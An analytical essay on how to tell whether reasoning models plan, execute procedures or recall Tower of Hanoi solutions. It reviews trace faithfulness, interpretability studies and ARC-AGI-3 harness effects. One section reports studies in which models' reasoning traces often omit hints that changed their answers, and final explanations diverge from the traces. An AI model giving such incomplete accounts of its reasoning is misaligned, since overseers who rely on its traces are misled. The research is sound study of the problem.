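*Circular Reasoning* (2026) presents a changed puzzle that can't be used as a test because it has no solution. A model had to move 18 disks so that the number of moves each disk made followed the Fibonacci sequence, with one move for the smallest disk. The smallest disk starts on top, so it has to move first, and its only move has to take it to the target peg. No larger disk can then be placed on that peg. The model went round in circles, but this is not evidence of how it solves the ordinary puzzle.

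A sound test would begin with irregular positions whose shortest solutions are exactly as long as the standard puzzle's. *Solving the Tower of Hanoi with Random Moves* (2013) draws positions at random from all 3^N in its analysis of random play, but these are on average a third closer to the goal than the standard start. Using them in the test would make the puzzle easier, which could hide a loss of accuracy.

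Goal recursion, which works from the largest disk down, can be used to find which starts to use. A disk that is already where the current goal needs it adds no moves. If disk k is out of place, it adds 2^(k−1) moves: one for the disk itself and 2^(k−1) − 1 to put the smaller disks on top of it afterwards. The solution therefore has the full 2^N − 1 moves only if every disk is out of place. Each disk can be out of place in two ways, so there are 2^N such starts.

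With five disks, that makes 32 starts that need 31 moves. Two are complete towers and the other 30 are irregular. The disks move in the same order from all of them, and once the largest disk has moved, the last 15 moves are those of a standard solution, so the first 15 are the real test. Using each peg as the target in turn gives 90 irregular puzzles to compare with 90 runs of the standard one. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, the difference would be more than three standard errors.

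Equal accuracy on the standard and changed puzzles would suggest that the model uses goal recursion or planning, while a sharp drop on the changed ones would suggest that it relies on the memorised list or the fixed circuit. To guard against other explanations, the experimenters should leave out the worked three-disk example, withhold tools and check beforehand that the model can correctly update a position after a given move.

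To tell planning from goal recursion, the experimenters would mix problems like the three-disk swap, where a detour through the spare peg is shorter, with problems where the direct route is shorter. They would ask for the shortest solution and record which route the model took. A solver that always took the same kind of route would be right only part of the time. Five disks have 243 positions, so a computer can easily find the shortest solutions.

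Changing the rules would be a further test of recall, if the solutions to the changed puzzle are not already in print. Allouche and Shallit list several published variants. In the "lazy" one, disks can move only between neighbouring pegs, so the first move of the standard three-disk solution is illegal. But a model might have seen that variant in training.

Puzzles with four pegs and a random start are more promising because a model would have no well-known procedure to follow. The usual four-peg method, the Frame–Stewart algorithm, builds an intermediate tower on a spare peg, and *Toward a Dynamic Programming Solution for the 4-peg Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2013) suggests that it may not suit random starts. Two versions of a purpose-built program each solved only 12 of 20 such puzzles, which had around 20 disks. A five-disk puzzle has only 1,024 positions, so an experimenter could compute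 every shortest solution.

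## What reasoning traces and activations reveal

Researchers can also keep the puzzle unchanged and study how a model reaches its answer. They can read its reasoning trace or examine its activations, the numbers its network computes while producing each token. A trace that considers where disk 1 could go and what would follow looks like planning. A trace that starts by checking whether the number of disks is odd looks like procedure execution, and one that contains only a finished list of moves looks like recall.

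A trace can mislead by having no effect on the answer, or by affecting it through a process that has little to do with what the words mean. For example, a model could recall the seven moves for three disks and add an explanation of the recursion because textbooks usually print the two together.

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, the symbols a model writes, from reasoning text, what those symbols mean when read as English. A language model computes each token in a separate cycle, and the tokens it has already written carry intermediate results from one cycle to the next. Tokens can carry these results regardless of what they mean in English.

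We can read a reasoning trace as a record of planning only if changing the trace changes the answer in the way the meaning of the new words would lead us to expect.

### Correct and incorrect attempts in Claude's traces

Shojaee and colleagues used a program to find every list of moves in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces and ran each list through the puzzle simulator, rather than relying on what the model wrote about its own reasoning. For each list, they recorded how far through the trace it appeared, whether it solved the puzzle and, if not, which move failed first.

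On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then wrote incorrect ones, which Shojaee and colleagues call overthinking. On moderately difficult puzzles, incorrect solutions tended to come before correct ones. On hard puzzles, it wrote no correct solutions. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, the share of correct solutions fell or fluctuated as the reasoning trace went on. With five to seven disks it rose slightly, and with eight or more it stayed close to zero.

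The researchers conclude that the model has a limited ability to correct itself. On hard puzzles, they write, it often fixates on an early wrong solution and wastes the rest of its token budget. That description is hard to reconcile with their finding that traces get shorter near the point of collapse and mostly end well below the token limit.

All three patterns could also come from repeated attempts with the same unreliable method. Suppose a model writes out a solution, checks it, and stops at the first correct one or after five attempts. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, the first solution is correct in nine traces out of ten. If the chance is 30%, the model solves 83% of the puzzles but writes at least one wrong solution first in almost two thirds of those. If the chance is 1%, only about 5% of the traces contain a correct solution. The order of right and wrong attempts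 therefore doesn't show how the model produced any of them.

The decline in accuracy on easy towers may be partly an artefact of how the researchers counted. When a trace repeated a list of moves, they kept only the first copy. The standard Tower of Hanoi has just one shortest solution, so once Claude had written it, any later list that counted had to contain extra moves or a mistake. If a model found the answer at once, wrote it out three more times while checking, and then wrote one wrong list, only the first success and the error would count, and accuracy would appear to fall from 100% to zero.

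Apple's instruction to write out every explored solution in full also shaped the traces. A model that follows it will appear to test whole solutions one after another, even if it would otherwise have worked differently. A model using goal recursion might write out the moves that take the top four of five disks to the spare peg. If the program extracted that list as a candidate, the simulator would count those correct moves as a failed solution.

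Text near the end of a trace may not contribute to the answer. *The Termination Circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, has settled on its answer about halfway through the trace for most of the school mathematics problems it solves. In those cases, the second half of the trace doesn't show how the model reached the answer.

Shojaee and colleagues also print extracts from the traces. In one, Claude is solving River Crossing with two pairs. It restates the rule about actors and agents, sends both actors across, and then flags a broken rule, although both agents are still on the other bank. The researchers label this a false alarm. The model seems to have misapplied the rule, if its words reflect what the network was doing.

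### Traces that help without making sense

It is hard to check whether reasoning written in ordinary language is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on traces that a program could check line by line. The models had about 380 million parameters, and their task was to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a record of an A* search, followed by the solution.

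A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell n, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still to go. Here the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. The algorithm always explores the cell with the smallest total next. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the starting cell has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3, and the trace records it as "create 1 3 c0 c3". Because A* compares positions by how close they are to the goal, it is planning in the sense used here. A model that writes a valid A* trace appears to be planning, too.

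The researchers replayed each trace and marked it invalid if it contained an illegal step, such as entering a wall. Invalid traces preceded 2% of the correct answers from a model trained and tested on mazes without loops, and 19% of those from a model trained and tested on mazes that could have loops. The share was about half for another model tested on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, although that model solved only 16% of those mazes.

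This first result is weaker than it looks, because the check counted a whole trace as invalid if even one line was illegal. A trace of 3,500 tokens has about 700 lines at five tokens a line. An invalid trace could still contain most of a sound search, which the model could have used.

In the second experiment, whose result is harder to dismiss, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces so that each training maze had its own correct solution but the search record of a different maze. They tested the networks on mazes of the type used in training and on caves generated by a random walk.

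| Training mazes | Text before the solution | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, random-walk caves | Correct answers with a valid trace, same type of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Without loops | Search of the same maze | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Search of another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| With loops | Search of the same maze | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
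| With loops | Search of another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

Training on traces from the wrong maze helped at least as much as training on traces from the right maze, and far more than training without traces. The networks trained on these mismatched traces never wrote a valid trace, yet solved more mazes of every type in the table. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions, widened the gap between accuracy and validity. On mazes with loops, the model trained on correct traces went from solving 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

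A trace can therefore look like search, and can improve a model's answers, without recording a search for the answer. It is less clear why the shuffled traces helped. The extra tokens may simply give the network more computation before it answers. It is also unclear why the correct traces didn't help more. A network trained on correct traces may learn to rely on them, so that one bad step can ruin its solution, whereas training on shuffled traces would not teach this reliance. If that is the explanation, the lower scores of the networks trained on correct traces are evidence that the traces influenced their answers.

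The researchers conclude only that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people can interpret, but don't need to. Their networks learned a single task with a vocabulary of 944 tokens, which is very different from a commercial model trained on ordinary language. However, they report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a general language model.

Their findings are also relevant to the shrinking traces in Apple's experiments. On mazes like those in its training, the loop-free model wrote longer traces for mazes that A* took longer to solve, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with loops, the correlation was 0.02. Given 100 grids with open space between start and goal, the model solved only five, and it often kept writing until it reached its length limit. A trace can therefore be long because a puzzle is unfamiliar, so its length is a poor measure of how much work the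 puzzle requires.

### What models leave out

Experimenters also test whether traces mention something known to have influenced the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

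In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes and extends this work. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two main models Apple tested, mentioned it 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, detailed trace may still be incomplete.

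Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. Among answers that a hint influenced, the share whose trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Low disclosure is therefore not common to all reasoning models. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so these measurements are rough.

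In a study that Young summarises, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A remembered solution to the Tower of Hanoi is also helpful, so a trace that doesn't mention memory is poor evidence that the model didn't use a remembered solution. A model may not even be able to report this influence, because learning a solution in training changed only the network's weights, whereas a hint appears in the prompt.

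The explanation a user sees is a worse guide than the trace to how a model reached its answer. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, reports that trace and answer diverged in 93.0% of the cases where the hint influenced gpt-oss-120b and 23.7% of those where it influenced DeepSeek-R1. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts, notes that some commercial models show users only a summary. Users of those models see a summary of the trace, which is itself only an account of how the model solved the puzzle.

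However, these experiments measure whether a trace omits the hint, and an incomplete trace can still contain the steps that led to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that a model may also mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect on its reasoning. Its experiments used small models with three to eight billion parameters.

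Multiple-choice questions also differ from long puzzles in how much a model needs its trace. A model can often pick one of four options without writing anything first, so its trace may only justify a choice it has already made. It can't easily work out hundreds of dependent moves that way, because a transformer performs only a limited amount of computation per token. Young cites work by Lanham and colleagues, who shortened and corrupted traces and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Results on hints therefore can't be applied directly to the Tower of Hanoi, and researchers have to alter the traces of models solving that puzzle to learn how the traces affect their moves.

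### Altering the trace

Several experiments on other tasks show that the text a reasoning model writes affects its answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The models scored about ten percentage points lower on a set of mathematics problems when their traces were suppressed. The researchers then examined attention, which a transformer divides among many parallel units called heads. As the models wrote their answers, the attention of certain heads in the middle layers moved through the trace in order, from the start of a solution to the point where the model began to reconsider it with words such as "wait".

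Attention shows where a network draws information from, but not whether that information affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the activations at important tokens in the trace, and found that this could reverse the final answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) traced the flow of information during multi-step arithmetic and concluded, in the words of their title, that *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace).

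*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this approach to a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both models solved about 95% of the problems when set to reason at length.

That figure can't be compared with Apple's results. When Igbinedion and colleagues gave the smaller of the two models standard seven-disk puzzles, it solved one of 30. The adapted task must have been much easier for the model, or the longer reasoning must have helped a lot. Either way, the study is about how models solve problems they can solve, not why they collapse on larger ones.

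The researchers found six main patterns in the traces, including identifying an analogy, solving the problem strategically as a person might, and searching systematically. These correspond loosely to the methods this dispute is about. Recognising that a problem resembles a familiar one could be the first step in recalling its solution or applying a known procedure, and systematic search would be planning if the model compared the positions it reached. The variety also suggests that a single model may use several methods on the same task.

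The researchers intervened in the strategic episodes, where the models often checked their own work. They corrected some wrong checks and corrupted some right ones. These edits affected the accuracy of the final solution, so the checks played a causal role in producing that solution.

Next, the researchers looked for the parts of the network responsible for checking. The gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers contain a set of small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them are used for each token. The researchers used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much one part contributes by changing its output while holding the rest fixed. A small number of experts had strong effects on checking, and the researchers could make a model start checking its work by combining those experts' outputs.

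The gpt-oss study provides the best evidence so far that a reasoning model's trace matters on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. It showed that the content of the checks made a difference, not just the presence of text before the answer. The maze experiments found no such effect for the content of the shuffled search records. The two results are compatible because Valmeekam and colleagues showed that traces can help without being meaningful, and the gpt-oss study found a case in which their meaning matters.

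But checking a move or a solution is different from planning it. A model might produce a move by following a rule, check that no disk lies on a smaller one, and correct the move if the check fails. This would be procedure execution with error correction, and editing the check would change the answer just as the researchers observed. To find evidence of planning, researchers would have to study the part of the trace where the model compares options, for example by editing the systematic searches.

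In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model checks its answers in a simpler setting. They used DeepSeek-R1's method to train a model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. This type of training tends to make a model's output very uniform, and the researchers used this uniformity to study the checking. In CountDown, too, a solver can test a finished answer without having looked ahead.

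### Lookahead inside the network

A model might also look ahead without writing about it. Such internal lookahead means that the activations contain information about a later step before the model writes it, and that altering this information changes what the model writes.

Researchers usually test the first half of this definition with a probe, a simple program trained to predict some fact from the activations. They test the second half by editing the activations, or replacing them with activations from a run on a different problem, and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

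An experiment on the board game Othello shows how this works, although it concerns state tracking and not lookahead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could nonetheless read the position of every piece from the activations. When the researchers flipped a piece in this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the internal board to predict moves.

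In 2025, Anthropic researchers found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku looks ahead when writing rhyming couplets. They reported that features representing candidate rhyme words become active at the end of the first line, before the model writes the second. The model then uses these features to shape the second line so that it leads to the rhyme. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting.

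Later work shows why both halves of the definition are necessary. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes on rhyming couplets. In all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, and it did so better in larger models. But replacing those activations changed the output only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they needed it, so the information at the line break had almost no effect.

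In Gemma-3-27B, the influence passed from the rhyme word to the line break at around the thirtieth layer. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which alone restored about 90% of the effect. A study using only probes would have reported planning in every model family, but Ma and Rui used interventions and found it in only one model.

Activations can also predict later text by coincidence. *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions a "breadcrumbs" explanation, in which the network computes information because it helps with the current token, and that information happens to be useful for predicting later ones. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier probing work, in which the signal was often weak. In GPT-2, a probe could predict tokens four places ahead, but only from some layers. Another study found little sign of information about later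 tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

Networks that play games have provided clearer examples of planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined the chess program Leela Chess Zero. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Jenner and colleagues trained readouts designed for chess and found representations of the best moves up to three plies (single-player turns) ahead. The same review describes a study by Bush and colleagues of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network's activations encoded the sequence of box moves needed to solve the level. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) aims to describe in detail how another Sokoban network plans.

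These results show that training can produce lookahead in a neural network, but not that language models have it. Leela and the Sokoban networks were each trained on a single game, in which choosing a good move usually depends on what happens several moves later. A language model learns from text, and in the standard Tower of Hanoi it can get every move right by following a rule, without looking ahead.

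### The gap for the Tower of Hanoi

Nobody seems to have published evidence that a language model solving the Tower of Hanoi represents later positions in its activations and uses them to choose a move. The gpt-oss study comes closest, but it examines written checks and the experts that trigger them. *Fluid Representations In Reasoning Models* (2026) examines activations on ordinary and disguised versions of Blocks World, but the disguise tests whether a model depends on familiar words, not how far ahead it looks. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists better methods among the things this young field still needs.

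Probing a model on the standard puzzle would be a poor way to fill this gap, because three out of four moves follow a fixed twelve-place cycle. A probe that read only the model's place in that cycle would predict all of those moves correctly, however far ahead they were, and the model could track its place just by counting moves. Accuracy of 75% on moves fifty steps away would therefore show only that the model was keeping count.

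The three-disk swap, in which a five-move detour is shorter than the seven-move direct route, would be a better test. The detour begins with disk 3 and the direct route with disk 1, so the first move shows which route the model has chosen. Researchers could look for information about both routes in the activations just before that move. They could then replace the activations that carry this information with those from a similar problem in which the direct route is shorter. If the model had compared the routes, it should now move disk 1 first.

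The switch alone would not be enough, because the copied activations might contain the chosen move and not the reasons for it. The researchers would need to change only what the network represents about the later positions. They would also need many such problems, with more disks and different pegs, to make sure the model had not just learned the answer to one small puzzle.

A reasoning model could instead compare the two routes in its trace. It might list the moves of both, count them, and write that the detour is two moves shorter. That would be planning by the definition used here, even if the activations contained no information about later moves until the model wrote them down. So failing to find lookahead in the activations would not show that the model doesn't plan.

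This version is easier to test because it requires editing only text. Researchers could stop the model after it has written out both routes, change the detour's moves and count so that it appears to take nine moves, and let the model continue. If the model was using the comparison, it should choose the direct route, unless it checks the edited lines and finds the mistake. It should still choose the detour if it had settled on that route for some other reason. The gpt-oss models would be suitable, since researchers can edit both their traces and their activations.

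## From puzzle results to claims about general reasoning

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about language models from puzzle results. Some argue that models can't reason in general because they break down on large puzzles, while others argue that they can because they solve puzzles that take people some thought. Both arguments assume that puzzle scores show whether a model can reason in general, and that assumption is their weakest part.

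"General reasoning" also has several meanings in this dispute. It can mean having a method that works on one puzzle at every size, or being able to find methods for unfamiliar problems. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has criticised neural networks since 1998, is concerned in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thinks should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. Evidence about one of these abilities is not necessarily evidence about the others.

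### The argument from collapse

The argument from failure on large puzzles has three steps:

1. Reasoning models fail on large puzzles even when they have room to answer.
2. A system that can reason in general can carry out a long procedure without a mistake.
3. So reasoning models can't reason in general.

Step 1 is broadly true of the models in Apple's experiments, which failed most eight-disk towers even though they had tokens left. The Apple paper's conclusion also depends on step 2, which critics rarely state when they reconstruct the argument.

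Colin Fraser, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, argues that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can't solve it can't carry out such a sequence. The argument is valid only if "a sequence" refers to sequences of the same length throughout. Solving eight disks takes 255 steps, so failure shows that a model can't reliably carry out 255 steps. If the same model solves five disks, it can carry out 31. A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right will still fail about a quarter of eight-disk puzzles, but it would be odd to say it can't follow logical steps.

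Mowshowitz objects that a model's failure on a particular test doesn't show that it can't do the task. The model may have had too few tokens, or may have declined the task. He grants that failure is often evidence of inability, but says how strong that evidence is depends on the circumstances.

Researchers can check some of those circumstances. Ryan Greenblatt, another critic quoted in the same post, bet that OpenAI's o3 or o4-mini would come close to solving most of the puzzles that fit within the token limit. In later tests by Igbinedion and colleagues, o4-mini did better than the two main models Apple had used, but it still failed most ten-disk puzzles. Neither a shortage of tokens nor a tendency to cut long answers short explains most of those failures, so the models of 2025, at least, did have trouble executing the procedure.

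Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, gave Marcus a version of the argument that doesn't depend on length. He said the researchers' point was that models did no better when given the algorithm and that their written reasoning did not look logical, not that people have no limits. But the models probably knew the algorithm already, and their written reasoning is uncertain evidence of how they reached their answers.

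### People fail at long towers too

Many people would also fail to write out the solution for eight or ten disks, and Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The Illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argues that this refutes step 2. Plenty of people lack the patience to work through a thousand moves by hand, he writes, but nobody concludes that they can't reason. Someone who gets the eleventh step wrong has still reasoned through the first ten.

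Neither Goedecke nor Marcus gives data on how well people solve the puzzle, though Marcus accepts that many fail at eight disks. Results would depend heavily on the conditions, because someone moving wooden disks can see the position at every step, while someone working in their head has to remember it. Mowshowitz repeats a commenter's question about how many disks a person would attempt mentally before refusing, and says he would stop at three, although he could do more. The fairest comparison with a reasoning model is probably a person with pen and paper, who can write down the position but has to remember to do it and copy it correctly.

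Even without such an experiment, the objection is enough to reject step 2 as a general rule. If some people can reason but can't write out 1,023 correct moves, then reasoning doesn't require flawless execution at that length.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus responds that machines should do better than people on such puzzles. He points out that we built calculators because people make arithmetical errors, and that ordinary programs already solve the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. He doesn't consider an AGI that does worse than existing software to be progress. He also argues that people tend to fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it.

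This is a reasonable standard for a system that someone wants to rely on. But it does not support the argument that a collapse in accuracy shows a failure of reasoning, because it replaces a claim about reasoning with a claim about reliability. A calculator meets the standard without reasoning. The point about memory is also weaker than it sounds, because much of a model's memory holds its weights. The model has to track the disks using the text in its context, which it can misread even when all of it is available.

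Marcus's argument about what users can infer from a test is better supported. A model that solves six disks may fail by eight, so someone who tested it only on small cases could wrongly conclude that it had mastered the puzzle. He adds that a model might handle one size of a task and fail at the next, so users would have to test everything. GPT-5.2 with voting showed this pattern on Checker Jumping, where it failed with 15 checkers a side but succeeded with 14 and 16.

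He is less persuasive when he asks why anyone would expect a model that fails at the Tower of Hanoi to cope with military strategy or molecular biology. Apple counted a solution as failed if it contained a single illegal move, and the model had no chance to correct it. Some real work is like that, but in much of it people can run tests, notice mistakes and go back to fix them. A model's error rate on long lists of moves is most informative about tasks where an unnoticed slip ruins the result.

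Some readers of the dispute don't need either conclusion. Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, says he cares whether language models have useful applications today, not whether they lead to AGI. He already found them useful, whether or not they could solve these puzzles.

### Having a method and carrying it out

Comparing models with people requires distinguishing between understanding a method and executing it without error, since either can occur without the other. A student may understand the recursion and still make a mistake on move 40, while a program can print all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle without understanding anything.

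Some tests of whether a solver has a method don't require a long flawless run. A solver with a method should be able to explain it, apply it from an interrupted position and recognise a wrong move. It should also make fewer mistakes when it doesn't have to keep track of the position itself. Models have passed some of these tests and failed others. Several could write a correct program, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning got stuck in loops even when software supplied the position after every move. That failure is much stronger evidence that it lacked a usable method than a mistake in a list of 255 moves would be.

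Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has long questioned claims about reasoning models, takes a position between the two extremes. In a message that Marcus quotes, he says that reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer outputs, without reliably learning any single underlying algorithm. He thinks this will be good enough for some uses. On this view, a model may have something that behaves like the method over a limited range, and that range can grow with training, so it is a mistake to ask simply whether the model has the method.

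### How far a narrow failure reaches

Some critics object to a common pattern of argument, in which researchers concede that neural networks do impressive things, show that they fail in a simple setting, and conclude that the impressive results were memorisation or shallow tricks. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers can compute it. In 2020, GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplication problems wrong, but later models solve them easily.

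According to this objection, researchers need more than a failure in a toy setting to claim that models have a fundamental limit. They need a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and they have to explain why the limit would matter for tasks that models do well, such as writing software, and why further work won't remove it. Apple's paper tests models on four puzzles but doesn't give this explanation.

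Another part of the objection is that true reasoning versus mere pattern matching is a false choice. Shojaee and colleagues frame their study partly as a question of whether the models are capable of generalizable reasoning or are using forms of pattern matching. But people rely on learned shortcuts too. Someone can catch a ball without solving the equations for its flight, and most mathematicians work from intuition well before they have a formal proof. If a solver with limited time has to use shortcuts, how well they carry over to new problems matters more than whether it uses them.

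Failure on the Tower of Hanoi is not a good basis for inferring a general inability to reason. If a model's abilities are a collection of shortcuts that carry over unevenly, success or failure on one task is only weak evidence about others. Earlier limitations have disappeared, but that is also only weak evidence that the next one will.

Marcus responds that other evidence supports the Apple results. He argues more generally that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training and poorly beyond them, a problem known as distribution shift. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he cites LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark on which accuracy on hard problems fell to zero once the designers controlled for problems that models might have seen. Elsewhere he cites a Salesforce study in which models scored only 35% on tasks that took several turns of conversation.

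The argument from distribution shift is stronger than the argument from collapse, because it concerns unfamiliar problems and doesn't assume that a reasoner never makes mistakes. But larger towers are a poor test of it. A ten-disk puzzle is less common in training text than a five-disk one, and its shortest solution is 33 times as long, so either difference could cause a failure. A better test would use unfamiliar problems that don't need a long, exact answer. The studies Marcus cites partly do this, but their results are for the models of 2025.

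### The argument from success

Mowshowitz notes that doing something proves ability, even though failing to do it doesn't prove inability. A correct list of moves therefore proves that a model can write out such a list, but not that it can reason or plan, because other methods can produce the same list.

A model doesn't have to reason to solve the standard Tower of Hanoi, so for this puzzle the argument from success rests on a false assumption. MAKER made more than a million correct moves with a small model that followed a rule in its prompt. Marcus criticizes models that can't solve the puzzle by pointing out that Herbert Simon solved it with a computer in 1957. But Simon's example also shows why success would prove little, since nobody thinks that a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi can therefore reason about anything else.

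Success with random starting positions and altered rules strengthens the case for general reasoning, but a procedure the model has already learned may still solve these versions. For stronger evidence, experimenters need problems for which the model is unlikely to have learned any procedure, and enough different ones that a chance match with a learned procedure can't explain the results.

### Games without instructions

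ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is an attempt to provide such problems. Each environment is a small turn-based game on a grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, players have to explore the game, build a model of how it works, decide what to aim for, and then plan and carry out a route there. A Tower of Hanoi prompt gives the rules and the goal, so the solver only has to find and carry out the moves.

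The score depends on how many actions a player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at the launch. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1, (h/a)²).

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The baseline comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary player would score well below 100%, even though people have solved every environment. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

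The best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. ARC Prize rescored the models in April, which put the best launch score at 0.50%. Since the organisers also planned to cut models off at five times the human count, a completed level should score at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model with a total of 0.50% would then have completed levels carrying at most an eighth of the weight. The low scores therefore reflected failure to finish levels, not just slow play.

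Within a few months, newer models surpassed those results, which had looked like strong support for Marcus. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% before Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under similar conditions and 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

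### What the harness changes

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, only the notes a model writes carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work. The table gives ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
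|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at its maximum setting in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also warns against its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure is Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

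OpenAI had examined the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

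OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a large gap too. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings of this kind as long as testers report them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects only to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

The gap suggests that much of the model's apparent inability to work out the games was difficulty retaining what it had already worked out. This is a broader problem than state tracking in the Tower of Hanoi. MAKER discarded its history after every move and still made no mistakes, because it needed only the position, the previous move and the rule. In an unfamiliar game, the history contains the only evidence of the rules, so a model that loses it loses the method as well as the position.

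This also affects how we should read other tests that ask for one move at a time. No model solved the 8-puzzle in Schepanowski and Ling's version, and the models may have failed partly because they had to restart their reasoning on every call.

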